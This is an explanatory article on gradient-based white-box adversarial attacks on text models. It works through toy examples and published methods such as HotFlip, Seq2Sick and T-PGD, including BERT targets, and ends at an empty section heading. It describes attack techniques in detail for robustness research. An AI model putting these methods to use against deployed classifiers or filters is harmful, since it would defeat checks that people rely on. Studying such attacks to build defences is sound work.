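# Gradient-based white-box adversarial attacks on text models and their limits under subword tokenisation

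## How a text classifier reads words and what counts as an attack

A gradient-based white-box attack searches for small changes of wording that make a text model err. The attacker has the model's parameters and uses them to compute gradients, which measure how fast the model's error grows as each number in its input changes. The target may be a classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, a fact-checking system, a search engine or a large language model. According to the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2019), researchers use such attacks to test how robust a model is, and sometimes to produce examples for training a more robust one.

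Gradient-based attacks came from image recognition. The term "adversarial example" dates from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which showed that an imperceptible change to a picture, found by optimising the input, could change a network's prediction at will. Attacks on text by the same means range from a 2016 attack on a small network that classified film reviews to searches on large language models in 2026. The method is awkward to apply to text because a gradient shows which way to adjust a number slightly, but words can't be adjusted by small amounts.

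### From a sentence to a loss

A text model works on tokens, the units of a fixed list called its vocabulary. A token can be a character, a word or a piece of a word; whole words are the easiest to follow. Take the sentence "I hate this movie", an example from the course slides of CMU (2026), Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, and a toy classifier with a vocabulary of five words and made-up parameters:

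| Token | One-hot vector | Embedding |
|---|---|---|
| I | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0.4) |
| hate | (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) | (−2, 0) |
| this | (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| movie | (0, 0, 0, 1, 0) | (0.4, 0) |
| love | (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) | (2, 0.4) |

A one-hot vector is as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 at the chosen token and 0 elsewhere. In a word-level model, that can mean 500,000 entries or more, according to a University of Washington lecture (Krishna, 2026). The vector also carries no information about meaning, so "motel" and "hotel" are as different from each other as any other two words. During training, the model learns a much shorter vector for each token, called an embedding, which does reflect meaning because words that appear in similar contexts tend to end up with similar numbers.

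Stack the five embeddings as the rows of a matrix E. To find the embedding of "hate", a program fetches row 2. Multiplying the one-hot vector by E gives the same result:

0·(0, 0.4) + 1·(−2, 0) + 0·(0, 0) + 0·(0.4, 0) + 0·(2, 0.4) = (−2, 0)

The zeros in the one-hot vector cancel every row except the one wanted, so the multiplication gives the same result as fetching that row. Programs fetch the row because it is faster, but the multiplication matters to an attacker because it also works with fractional values, whereas there is no row 2.1 to fetch. Calculus can therefore show how the output would respond if the 1 fell to 0.99, or if the 0 in the place of "love" rose to 0.01. Since every step from the one-hot vectors to the model's final answer is ordinary arithmetic, these rates of change can be calculated backwards from the answer to the input.

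The toy classifier then averages the sentence's four embeddings, which gives h = (−0.4, 0.1). (Practical models use a recurrent, convolutional or transformer network instead of an average.) Next, the classifier multiplies h by one row of weights per class, (−2, −1) for negative and (2, 1) for positive, and gets two class scores, 0.7 and −0.7. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The classifier gives the sentence a probability of 0.80 of being negative and 0.20 of being positive. The chapter *Neural Networks* in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), explains these last steps.

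The loss measures how far the prediction is from the correct label. Classifiers commonly use the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives that label. The model gives "I hate this movie" a probability of 0.80 of being negative, which is the correct label, so the loss is −ln 0.80, or about 0.22. If that probability were 0.99, the loss would be 0.01; if it were 0.20, the loss would be 1.6.

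### The gradient in training and in attack

The gradient is the list of rates at which the loss changes as each input number changes. Write J for the loss and e for the embedding of one token, with d numbers in it. Then

∇ₑJ = (∂J/∂e₁, …, ∂J/∂e_d)

Backpropagation computes the gradient by starting at the loss and working backwards, multiplying together the rates of change at each step. A single backward pass covers every token in the sentence. For "hate" in the toy classifier, the gradient is about (0.20, 0.10). Raising the first number of the embedding by 0.1, from −2 to −1.9, should raise the loss by about 0.02, and it does. This is a first-order estimate, which treats the loss as a straight line. It is very good for tiny steps but can be poor for long ones.

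Because the embedding is the one-hot vector x multiplied by E, one more step takes the gradient all the way to the input:

∇ₓJ = E ∇ₑJ

The result has one entry per vocabulary token. At the position of "hate", the entries are 0.04 for "I", −0.40 for "hate", 0 for "this", 0.08 for "movie" and 0.44 for "love". The gradient includes a rate for "love" even though the word does not occur in the sentence.

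Training and attack use the same loss and the same backward pass, and differ in what they hold fixed. Lecture notes from MIT set them down as a pair of problems, where θ stands for the model's parameters, y for the label and δ for a change to the input:

Training: minimise loss(θ, x, y) over θ

Attack: maximise loss(θ, x + δ, y) over δ, with δ in Δ

Training changes a model's parameters to lower the loss over many examples, while an attacker leaves the parameters fixed and changes one input to raise the loss. Δ is the set of changes the attacker may make. For images, Δ is easy to choose because we can require every change to be small.

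Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the best-known recipe for images, the fast gradient sign method. It moves every pixel value by the same small amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

In their demonstration, ε was 0.007, the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey, reports that the classifier labelled the original picture a panda with 57.7% confidence and the altered one a gibbon with 99.3%. The two pictures look the same to a person. Goodfellow and colleagues explain that many small changes add up. If a unit in the network has n inputs and weights of average size m, changing every input by ε in the direction of its weight shifts the unit's output by εmn. With 100,000 inputs, an average weight of 0.01 and ε at 0.007, the shift is 7, although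 no single pixel has visibly changed. Random noise of the same size shifts the output far less because its effects mostly cancel, while the gradient shows which way to change each input so that the effects add up.

None of this applies directly to words. If the attacker moves the embedding of "hate" from (−2, 0) to (−1.98, 0.01), the loss rises a little, but no row of E contains those numbers, so there is no corresponding word to type. *Elephant in the Room* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2020) gives this as the reason image attacks do not apply directly to text. Rounding the changed vector to the nearest real token does not help much in the toy case, because that token is still "hate". If the attacker excludes "hate", the nearest row is "this", two units away, and the sentence becomes "I this this movie". The attacker also cannot spread small changes across the sentence, because each of its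 four tokens is either kept or replaced by a different one.

### The two conditions of an adversarial example

An adversarial example has to meet two conditions. The model's answer changes from right to wrong, and the true label does not change. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) has both in its definition: the network's label changes "while a human would still classify the input as belonging to the same class". In symbols, with f for the model, x for the original and x′ for the altered input,

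f(x) = y and f(x′) ≠ y, where y is the true label of both x and x′

The true label is the one a competent human reader would give the altered text, regardless of the label the dataset gives the original. Some attackers aim for any wrong label and others for a particular one, but with only two classes these aims are the same.

In image attacks, a tight limit on how much each pixel can change is usually enough to preserve the true label, since a slightly altered panda still looks like a panda. No such limit works for text, because changing one word or even one letter can reverse what a sentence means. Zhang and colleagues give the example of deleting a negation, which turns a bad review into a good one. In the toy classifier, the largest gradient entry at the position of "hate" was for "love". If the attacker makes that swap, the model's answer goes from 80% negative to 94% positive, and the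 loss against the old label rises sharply. But "I love this movie" is a positive sentence, so the model is right and the attack has failed.

Xu and colleagues use "amazing" and "awful" to make the same point, that attacking a sentiment classifier would be trivial if the altered text did not have to keep its true label. They also mention a less obvious swap, "good" for "tolerable", where a reader might hesitate. Neither the number of changed words nor the distance between embeddings settles such cases. Xu and colleagues consider whether the original label survives to be inherently a human decision, so someone has to ask human readers. They also ask that the altered text be fluent. This is a separate requirement, since a reader may easily recognise a garbled review as hostile, so that its true label stands, and still notice that someone has tampered with it.

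### White-box and black-box access

The discussion so far has assumed a white-box attack, in which the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute its gradients by backpropagation. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit text and see the model's output, which may be a score for each class or just the label.

White-box access reduces the work of finding which words to change. TextFooler, a black-box attack that Xu and colleagues tested, finds the most important words by deleting them one at a time and recording how the classifier's scores change. For a review of 82 words, the average length in one of their test sets, this takes about 82 queries before the attacker has replaced anything, and each candidate replacement then takes another. If the service returns only labels, the attacker has even less information. With white-box access, one backward pass gives a rate for every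 token at every position. These rates only estimate the effect of a change, so a careful attacker still runs the model on the most promising changes.

An attacker without access to a model's parameters may still benefit from a gradient method, with some loss of precision, so the line between white-box and black-box access is not firm. Zhang and colleagues describe an image attack by Papernot and colleagues, who trained a substitute model on the labels that the target returned, computed gradients on the substitute, and used the resulting examples to attack the target. This can work because adversarial examples often transfer between models. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* reported that examples made for one network remained hard for others, including networks trained on different data.

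### Characters, words and subwords

The type of token a model uses determines which changes an attacker can make in a single move. The three main types are characters, words and subwords. A character-level model splits "lower" into l, o, w, e, r. A word-level model keeps it whole if it is in the vocabulary and otherwise replaces it with a catch-all "unknown" token. A subword model may split it into "low" and "er".

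*Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) introduced byte pair encoding, a subword method that lecturers at the University of Washington now call universal. It was meant to let a translation system handle words that did not appear in its training text. The vocabulary starts with single characters and a marker for the end of a word. The algorithm counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in the training text, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats. The only setting is the number of merges, and each merge adds one entry to the vocabulary.

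Sennrich and colleagues give a small example with four words: "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider". The pair "r" plus end marker occurs twice, in "newer" and "wider", and no pair occurs more often, so the algorithm can merge it first. The next merges join "l" and "o" into "lo", then "lo" and "w" into "low", then "e" and the word-final "r" into a word-final "er". To split new text, the tokeniser starts from characters and applies the merges in the order they were learned. "Lower" was not among the four words, but it splits into the known tokens "low" and "er". In a full-sized corpus, common words become single tokens, while rare words stay split into pieces that need not mean anything. One of their vocabularies, for example, split "asinine" into "as", "in" and "ine".

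Their counts for a German training corpus show the compromise that subwords strike:

| Unit | Length of corpus in tokens | Distinct tokens | Unknown tokens in a test text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 100 million | 1,750,000 | 1,079 |
| Characters | 550 million | 3,000 | 0 |
| Subwords (byte pair encoding) | 112 million | 63,000 | 0 |

Subwords leave no unknown words, as characters do, while the text grows by only 12% instead of more than fivefold.

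The effect of a typing error that replaces one letter depends on how the model splits text into tokens. In a character-level model, the error changes exactly one token. In a word-level model, it usually turns the whole word into the unknown token, whatever the letter was; Xu and colleagues left character changes out of their tests for this reason. In a subword model, it can split the word into different pieces, often more of them, so changing one word may not change just one token. This is an obstacle for word substitution in BERT, a widely used subword model.

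## Gradient ascent on word embeddings in the 2016 attack on a film-review classifier

The earliest gradient attacks on text targeted word-level models, where replacing a word always means replacing exactly one token. The attacker can begin as with an image, by moving a word's embedding a short way in the direction that raises the loss. One step of this gradient ascent is

e′ = e + ε · g/‖g‖

Here e is the word's embedding, g is the gradient of the loss with respect to e, and ‖g‖ is the gradient's length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Dividing g by ‖g‖ gives a vector of length 1 in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The attacker chooses the step length ε, and e′ is the point where the step ends. This step changes each entry of the embedding in proportion to the corresponding entry of the gradient, whereas the fast gradient sign method changes every entry by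 the same amount.

The attacker then has to round e′ to the nearest real word. Suppose a model has two-number embeddings for three words, "good" (1.0, 0.0), "fine" (0.6, 0.3) and "bad" (−1.0, 0.1), and the gradient at "good" is (−0.6, 0.8), which already has length 1. These numbers are invented. The result depends on the length of the step:

| ε | e′ | Distance to "good" | Distance to "fine" | Distance to "bad" | Word after rounding |
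|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | (0.88, 0.16) | 0.20 | 0.31 | 1.88 | good |
| 0.4 | (0.76, 0.32) | 0.40 | 0.16 | 1.77 | fine |
| 3.0 | (−0.80, 2.40) | 3.00 | 2.52 | 2.31 | bad |

With a step of 0.2, the loss at e′ is higher than at "good", but rounding to the nearest word returns "good", as it does for any step shorter than about 0.26. A step of 0.4 rounds to "fine", which might mislead the model while a reader still sees a favourable review. A step of 3 ends 2.31 away from the nearest word, "bad", which reverses the true label. Short steps therefore tend to leave the word unchanged, even though the gradient is most reliable over short distances, while long steps can end almost anywhere.

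### The attack on film reviews

*Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) attacked a film-review classifier. The survey *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts* (2019) describes it as the first study of adversarial examples in text. The classifier was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a type of recurrent network. Recurrent networks read a text one word at a time and carry a set of numbers, the state, from each word to the next. An LSTM also has a memory cell that allows it to keep or drop earlier information. The dictionary held 10,000 frequent words plus one special token for all other words, and each entry had an embedding of 128 numbers. The network averaged the LSTM's outputs over the whole review and passed the average to a softmax, which gave the probabilities of "positive" and "negative". After training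 on a little over 2,000 reviews, it classified all of them correctly, but only 78.21% of 500 test reviews.

Instead of the gradient of the loss, Papernot and colleagues used the Jacobian, a table of the rates at which each output of a model changes with each input:

J[i, j] = ∂fⱼ/∂xᵢ

For the film-review model, xᵢ is the 128-dimensional embedding of the i-th word and fⱼ is the score of class j before the softmax, so each entry of the table is a list of 128 rates. A recurrent network feeds its state back into itself, and backpropagation can't run around a loop, so the standard remedy is to unfold the network into a chain with one copy for each word. With only two classes, lowering the score of the predicted class is enough, so the attacker needs only the table's column for that class.

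To replace a word, the attack looks for the dictionary entry that lies in the right direction. With D for the dictionary, z for the embedding of a candidate word and y for the class the model currently predicts, the rule in their pseudocode amounts to

choose the z in D that minimises ‖sgn(xᵢ − z) − sgn(J[i, y])‖

The function sgn keeps only the sign of each number. If an entry of J[i, y] is positive, raising the corresponding number in the embedding raises the score of the current class. The attacker wants to lower that score, so the candidate word should have a smaller number there than the original word, which makes that entry of xᵢ − z positive too. Subtracting the candidate from the original is therefore correct. The paper's prose instead describes the difference as candidate minus original, and implementing that literally would select words that strengthen the current prediction.

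Matching signs avoids the problem of a short step rounding back to the same word, but it ignores distance. In the invented example, the Jacobian entry for "good" is (0.6, −0.8), the reverse of the loss gradient, because the positive score falls as the loss rises. Subtracting "fine" from "good" gives (0.4, −0.3), and subtracting "bad" gives (2.0, −0.1). Both differences have the same signs as the Jacobian entry, so both words match perfectly, although "bad" is four times as far from "good" as "fine" is. The rule also doesn't favour words that have a similar meaning or fit the grammar of the sentence.

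The attack selects a word in the review, replaces it by this rule, and repeats until the model's answer changes. On average it changed 9.18 words in reviews of 71.06 words, about one word in eight, and it brought the model's error rate to 100%. Since the procedure sets no limit on the number of replacements, the number of words changed is a better measure of the model's weakness than the error rate. The 100% error rate was also measured on the 2,000 training reviews, all of which the model had classified correctly before the attack. The model misclassified more than a fifth of unseen reviews without any attack, and Papernot and colleagues give no attack results for those reviews.

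The altered reviews do not read well. In the one example Papernot and colleagues print, "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night" becomes "Excellent wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night", and the classifier switches from negative to positive. A reader would still call the sentence negative, so it meets both conditions of an adversarial example, but it is not ordinary English. They remark that their algorithm inserts words with strongly positive connotations. Nine such words in a 71-word review could leave a reader unsure what the reviewer thought, and the experiment did not include human readers. *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts* attributes the likely grammatical errors to what it describes as a random choice of words to replace. The rule for picking replacements would probably cause errors however those words were chosen, since it put an adjective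 where a pronoun had been. Papernot and colleagues left grammar to future work, along with attacks by someone who lacks the model's parameters.

A second experiment in the same paper shows how much of the difficulty comes from attacking words. The recurrent network mapped one sequence of numbers to another, using 100 synthetic pairs, with each sequence ten steps long. The attackers could change any input number by any amount, so they did not need to round. They looked for inputs with a large effect on the output they wanted to change and little effect on the rest. In their example, large changes to two input values altered two chosen output values. The paper gives no success rate for this experiment.

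### Rounding every word at once

In 2018, Gong and colleagues stayed closer to the image method by moving all the embeddings in a text and then replacing each with its nearest real word. *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (2021) objects that this treats every token as equally vulnerable and produces word salad. As the invented example suggests, if a single ε applies to the whole text, a step long enough to change one word will usually change many of the words around it too, including words that don't affect the classifier's answer.

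Xu and colleagues measured how much the attacks changed the wording of Yelp reviews of up to 50 words. Their target was an LSTM that processes text in both directions and gives more weight to important words. Its accuracy before the attacks was 96.8%. They tuned each attack to bring accuracy down to between 70% and 80%, then compared the successful examples with the originals using BLEU, which scores the overlap in wording between two texts from 0 to 100.

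| Attack | How it changes words | Accuracy after attack | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGM | Moves all embeddings by the sign of the gradient, then rounds | 72.7% | 2.7 |
| FGVM | Moves all embeddings in proportion to the gradient, then rounds | 77.8% | 4.6 |
| DeepFool | Searches for the best direction to move the embeddings, then rounds | 72.1% | 3.1 |
| TYC | Rounds in the same way, but swaps in the new words one at a time | 75.3% | 41.2 |
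| HotFlip | Scores every word swap from one gradient | 75.3% | 80.0 |

A BLEU score below 5 means almost none of the original wording remains. Even when FGM lowered accuracy by less than four points, to 93.0%, its BLEU score was only 34.6. TYC also gets its replacement words from rounding, but it swaps them in one at a time, starting with the most vulnerable positions, and preserves far more of the text. Much of the damage therefore seems to come from changing words unnecessarily. Rounding probably accounts for some of the rest, since TYC still scores about half as high as HotFlip.

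### Embedding noise in training

The same gradient step is useful to someone who never needs to return to text. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, used it to train better classifiers. They joined the embeddings of a whole review into one long vector s and added the noise

r = −ε · g/‖g‖, where g is the gradient of log p(y | s)

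The minus sign makes this the same step as before, because the loss is the negative log probability. At each training step they computed the worst direction for the current model, moved the embeddings that way, and trained the model to still give the correct label. They first rescaled the embeddings to a fixed average and spread, because otherwise the model could have made the noise insignificant by learning very large embeddings.

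Miyato and colleagues use the method to stop the classifier from depending too closely on its training examples. They do not present it as a defence, since an attacker who can only submit text can't supply a perturbed embedding. On film reviews from IMDb, the method reduced the test error from 7.39% to 6.21%. Random noise reduced it only to 7.20%, which suggests that the direction of the noise matters. A variant that trains the model to keep its prediction stable needs no labels, so it could also use 50,000 unlabelled reviews, and it reached 5.91%. However, on short film-review snippets from Rotten Tomatoes, this variant alone raised the error from 17.9% to 19.1%.

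Miyato and colleagues' analysis of the trained embeddings also shows a danger in rounding. In the model trained without this noise, "bad" was the third-nearest neighbour of "good". They attribute this to grammar, since both words are adjectives that fit the same nouns. An attacker who rounds in such a space can easily reverse a review's meaning with what looks like a small move. Adversarial training pushed "bad" down to 19th place, since it trained the model to keep its sentiment prediction stable under small changes to an embedding.

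*Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (2018) reports that noise of this kind hardly ever produces effective adversarial texts. Its own method replaces only the word with the largest perturbation, choosing a substitute that matches the perturbation's direction. In one example, changing "this" to "that" flipped a sentiment prediction from negative to positive without altering the meaning. A direction in embedding space can therefore lead to a harmless-looking swap, but one example doesn't establish how often this happens.

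### Penalties that keep vectors near words

In *Seq2Sick*, Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2018) converted the altered vectors back to real words during the search. They attacked sequence-to-sequence models, which turn one text into another, as in translation and summarisation. Their main attack looked for a small change to the input that would make a chosen keyword appear in the output. They had first tried rounding the vectors to the nearest words only after the search, but this failed on all 100 texts they tested from Gigaword, a summarisation dataset. The best vectors lay far from any word, and the rounded text no longer had the same effect.

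Their attack, Seq2Sick, looks for changes δ that make the following sum as small as possible:

L(X + δ) + λ₁ Σᵢ ‖δᵢ‖ + λ₂ Σᵢ min_w ‖xᵢ + δᵢ − w‖

X stands for all the input embeddings, and δᵢ is the change to the embedding xᵢ of the i-th word. L is low when the model produces the desired output, so the attacker uses gradient descent here instead of gradient ascent. The weights λ₁ and λ₂, both 1 in the keyword experiments, set the strength of the two penalties.

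The λ₁ term, known as a group lasso, keeps most words unchanged by penalising the length of each word's change, δᵢ. The more common penalty on squared length encourages the search to spread changes across words, because moving one word by 1 gives a penalty of 1, while moving two words by 0.5 each gives only 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. With unsquared lengths, the penalty is 1 in both cases. In each iteration, the algorithm also shortens every δᵢ by a fixed amount, or sets it to zero if it is no longer than that amount, so words that contribute little return exactly to their original values.

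The λ₂ term adds the distance from each moved vector to its nearest real word w. In the example with "good", the step of 3 would add 2.31 to the sum, compared with 0.16 for the step of 0.4. This makes the search less likely to enter empty regions, where rounding is least predictable. The algorithm also rounds to real words in every iteration, not just at the end, so each new gradient applies to a text that someone could type.

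The penalties made a large difference. The model under attack was a word-level LSTM in both tasks:

| Task and average input length | Keywords required | Success rate | Words changed on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation (Gigaword), 30.1 words | 1 | 99.8% | 2.04 |
| | 2 | 96.5% | 4.96 |
| | 3 | 43.0% | 8.86 |
| English–German translation, 11.5 words | 1 | 100% | 1.8 |
| | 2 | 91.0% | 4.0 |
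| | 3 | 69.6% | 5.3 |

In another test, Cheng and colleagues tried to make every word of a summary differ from the word originally in that position. They succeeded for 84% to 86% of texts, depending on the dataset, by changing an average of two or three words in each.

Success here means only that the output changed as the attacker wanted. To make "police arrest" appear in a summary, the attack altered a sentence about North Korea entering its fourth winter of food shortages so that it began "north detectives is apprehended its fourth winter". The summary became "north police arrest fourth winter of food shortages". The altered input is ungrammatical, and because it now mentions detectives and an arrest, the correct summary is unclear. Cheng and colleagues checked whether meaning was preserved with an automatic sentiment classifier, which gave a different result for only 2.2% of 500 altered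 sentences. This is weak evidence that the meaning survived, because replacing "korea" with "detectives" changes the subject of a sentence without making it more positive or negative.

Cheng and colleagues also argue that the altered texts keep their syntactic structure, based on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. On one dataset, perplexity rose from 102 for the originals to 160 with one required keyword and 352 with two. The larger increase suggests that the harder attacks, at least, don't preserve the structure. Against a transformer that reads subwords, the one-keyword attack had a 17% lower success rate. They attribute this to the transformer's design, but the comparison changed both the network and the type of token, so it can't separate the two causes.

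### Decoding with a masked language model

A nearest-word search picks a word for each position without using the rest of the sentence. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Bridge the Gap Between CV and NLP!*, replaced it with a masked language model, a network trained to fill in hidden words from their context. The last layer of such a model, for example BERT, is the masked-language-model head. It takes the vector computed for a position and scores every token in the vocabulary. Because that vector reflects the surrounding words, the highest-scoring token is more likely to fit the sentence.

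Textual projected gradient descent (T-PGD) starts by hiding one random word and adding a little random noise to the embeddings. The altered embeddings pass through most of the layers of a BERT model, and the head decodes the result into a candidate text. If the candidate does not fool the target, the attack computes the gradient of the loss, takes another small normalised step and decodes again. If the total change exceeds a set limit, the attack resets it.

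Each step continues from the altered vector, even if the head has just decoded it as the original word. In the invented example, an attacker who rounds after every step of 0.2 returns to "good" each time. Two such steps in the same direction without rounding reach (0.76, 0.32), where the nearest word is "fine". Small steps can thus add up to a change of word, and the attacker can recompute the gradient along the way instead of relying on one long step.

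Yuan and colleagues added two safeguards to preserve the original meaning. A second term in the loss rewards vectors from which the head can still reconstruct the original sentence. The attack also uses the dictionary database WordNet to discard candidates that contain antonyms of the original words, because antonyms often have similar embeddings.

The attacker computes gradients on a locally trained BERT model, and the target returns only its predicted label, so the attack is white-box on the local model and black-box on the target. On SST-2, a set of short film-review sentences, it succeeded on 97.00% of the sentences that a BERT target had classified correctly. Its success rate against three other pretrained models ranged from 93.59% to 97.29%. Replacing the gradient with random noise of the same mean and variance still gave a success rate of 47.48% against BERT, so a good part of the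 result comes from decoding many noisy variants and testing each one on the target. Using the gradient roughly doubles the success rate. Removing the reconstruction term raised the success rate to 100% but lowered an automatic measure of similarity to the original from 0.92 to 0.79.

The decoder does not guarantee fluent text. One published example turns "the movie bounces all over the map" into "the movie bounce & all over & map". Another changes "a high school film project" to "a unique school film project", which softens the insult. Yuan and colleagues asked three judges to label 100 original SST-2 sentences and 100 altered ones without knowing which were which. The judges rated grammar and fluency at 4.63 out of 5 for the originals and 3.52 for the altered texts. Their labels matched the original labels for 92% of the originals but only 68% of the altered texts. The 97% success rate therefore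 considerably overstates how often the attack produced a true adversarial example.

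## HotFlip, which scores every character or word swap from one gradient

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) uses the gradient to estimate how much the loss would rise if one token replaced another, for every possible replacement at every position. It considers only real tokens, whereas an attacker who moves an embedding first and then looks for a word may find no suitable word where the move ends. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues designed the attack for a classifier that reads characters and then adapted it to one that reads words.

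### The swap score

Suppose the token at position i is a, and the attacker considers replacing it with b. In the one-hot vector for that position, the entry for a falls from 1 to 0 and the entry for b rises from 0 to 1. The swap is therefore a vector v with −1 at a, 1 at b and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying each entry of the gradient by the matching entry of v and adding the results gives the first-order estimate of the change in loss:

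J(x + v) − J(x) ≈ ∇ₓJ · v = ∂J/∂x[i, b] − ∂J/∂x[i, a]

The swap score is thus the gradient entry for the new token minus the entry for the old one. In the toy classifier's sentence "I hate this movie", the gradient entry for "hate" at its own position was −0.40, so every replacement gains 0.40 just by removing "hate":

| Replacement for "hate" | Gradient entry | Swap score | Actual rise in loss |
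|---|---|---|---|
| love | 0.44 | 0.84 | 2.64 |
| movie | 0.08 | 0.48 | 1.09 |
| I | 0.04 | 0.44 | 0.95 |
| this | 0 | 0.40 | 0.82 |

Each of the four scores is less than half the actual rise in loss, because the loss climbs more steeply as the prediction gets worse. This doesn't matter much to an attacker, who only needs to know which swap is best, and the scores rank the four words correctly. A correct ranking is guaranteed for the toy classifier, because its loss depends on a single weighted sum of the embeddings, but not for larger networks. *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation* (Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou, 2018) reports a rank correlation of only 0.61 between estimated and actual rises.

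The score has a second form that uses embeddings. Each entry of the one-hot gradient is a token's embedding multiplied by g, the gradient with respect to the embedding at that position, so the difference between two entries is

score = (e_new − e_old) · g

The two forms give identical numbers. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) uses the embedding form, which it credits to HotFlip, to pick the token replacements that would most harm a student model trained on the altered text.

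In the earlier example with three invented embeddings, "good" was (1.0, 0.0), "fine" (0.6, 0.3) and "bad" (−1.0, 0.1), and the gradient at "good" was (−0.6, 0.8). The scores for replacing "good" are

fine: (−0.4, 0.3) · (−0.6, 0.8) = 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.48

bad: (−2.0, 0.1) · (−0.6, 0.8) = 1.20 + 0.08 = 1.28

HotFlip would therefore choose "bad", which reverses the meaning of the review. Rounding after a step of 0.4 gave "fine", and the sign-matching rule of the 2016 attack could not distinguish between the two words. The swap score multiplies the distance between the old and new embeddings by the cosine of the angle between the swap and the gradient. "Fine" has the higher cosine, 0.96 against 0.64, but "bad" scores higher overall because it is four times as far away.

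The formula doesn't account for meaning, so an unrestricted word-level attack will tend to find swaps that change the true label, such as replacing "love" with "hate". Character swaps are less likely to do this because people can usually recognise a word with one wrong letter.

### Insertions, deletions and several changes

The classifier that Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked stores each word in a row of fixed length and fills the unused places with padding. Inserting a character moves the rest of the word one place to the right, which amounts to a series of character swaps, or "flips". To turn "past" into "pas!t", for example, the attack flips the fourth character from "t" to "!" and the fifth from padding to "t". Deleting the first letter of "ships" takes five flips, because the other four letters each move one place to the left and padding fills the fifth place.

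The score for an insertion or deletion is the sum of the scores for its flips, divided by √(2N), where N is the number of flips. The divisor is the length of the combined swap vector, which has N entries of −1 and N entries of 1. Dividing by it prevents an operation from scoring high merely because it moves many letters. In their translation study, Ebrahimi and colleagues also allowed two neighbouring characters to be exchanged, which takes two flips, and reported that normalising the scores made little difference.

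One change is often not enough to fool a classifier. After each change the attacker has a new text with a new gradient, so the old scores no longer apply exactly. A greedy search makes the best-scoring change, computes the gradient again and repeats. It can miss combinations in which a weaker first change leads to a much stronger second one. A beam search reduces this risk by keeping the b most promising altered texts at each step and extending all of them. For a sequence of three changes c₁, c₂ and c₃, HotFlip ranks by

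score(c₁, c₂, c₃) = ∂J(x₀)/∂c₁ + ∂J(x₁)/∂c₂ + ∂J(x₂)/∂c₃

Here x₀ is the original text, x₁ is the text after the first change, and x₂ is the text after the first two. Each term is the estimate for one change, computed on the text just before that change. Errors in these estimates can add up along the sequence. The translation study therefore replaced the earlier terms with the actual loss reached so far, which the model has already computed, and used an estimate only for the next change. This gave better results.

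### Why the attack needs the model's parameters

Backpropagation multiplies together rates of change that depend on the model's parameters, so an attacker without the parameters can't run it. For images, the attacker can still approximate the gradient by submitting two pictures that differ by a tiny amount, dividing the difference in score by the size of the change, and repeating this in many directions.

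A text interface doesn't allow this because the attacker can submit "hate" or "love", but not a vector that is 99% "hate" and 1% "love". In *Don't Search for a Search Method*, Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021) tried to adapt the image method by replacing the tiny changes with swaps to nearby words. They measured how each swap changed the model's score, averaged the results into a direction, moved the word's embedding that way, and rounded to a real word. They used public embeddings because the attacker could not see the model's own.

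This attack succeeded on 97.9% of texts against a BERT classifier of film reviews, using an average of 119 queries and no rules on preserving meaning. Random swaps, repeated until the label changed, succeeded on 98.7% with only 16 queries, but they changed 37.5% of the words, compared with 17.8% for the estimated gradient. The gradient estimate may not be the reason fewer words changed, because that attack also ranked the words by importance before it started. Under strict rules on similarity, the success rates were 20.4% for the estimated gradient and 17.3% for random swaps, but those rules left the average word with fewer than one permitted replacement, so any search method had few options.

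Estimating a gradient is harder still if the service returns only a label, since most single swaps leave the label unchanged and so give no information about the loss. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) write in *LBA* that most commercial interfaces return only labels. They list several attacks that estimate gradients from labels alone, and say that later attacks tried to make the estimates more accurate and use fewer queries.

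An attacker who receives the model's scores could try every swap without using the gradient. This would give the exact change in loss for each swap, which HotFlip's swap score only estimates, but it would take far more computation. In a text of 300 characters with an alphabet of 70, each character has 69 possible replacements, so there are 300 × 69 = 20,700 swaps to try, and each needs a forward pass, the computation from input to output. HotFlip scores all of them with one forward pass and one backward pass. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) describes the saving in the same terms.

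The gap widens with several changes. For a beam of width b and up to r changes, Ebrahimi and colleagues state that HotFlip needs O(br) forward passes and as many backward passes, while trying every swap needs O(brL|V|) forward passes. L is the length of the text, |V| is the size of the alphabet, and O(…) means that the number of passes grows in proportion to the expression in brackets. With a beam of 10 and up to 30 changes, attacking the 300-character text would take roughly 300 passes in each direction with HotFlip, and about 6.2 million forward passes by trying every swap.

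Few black-box attackers would try every swap, so this comparison shows the most queries that gradient access can save. A random search needs fewer queries than trying every swap, but it finds less effective changes.

### The attack on news texts

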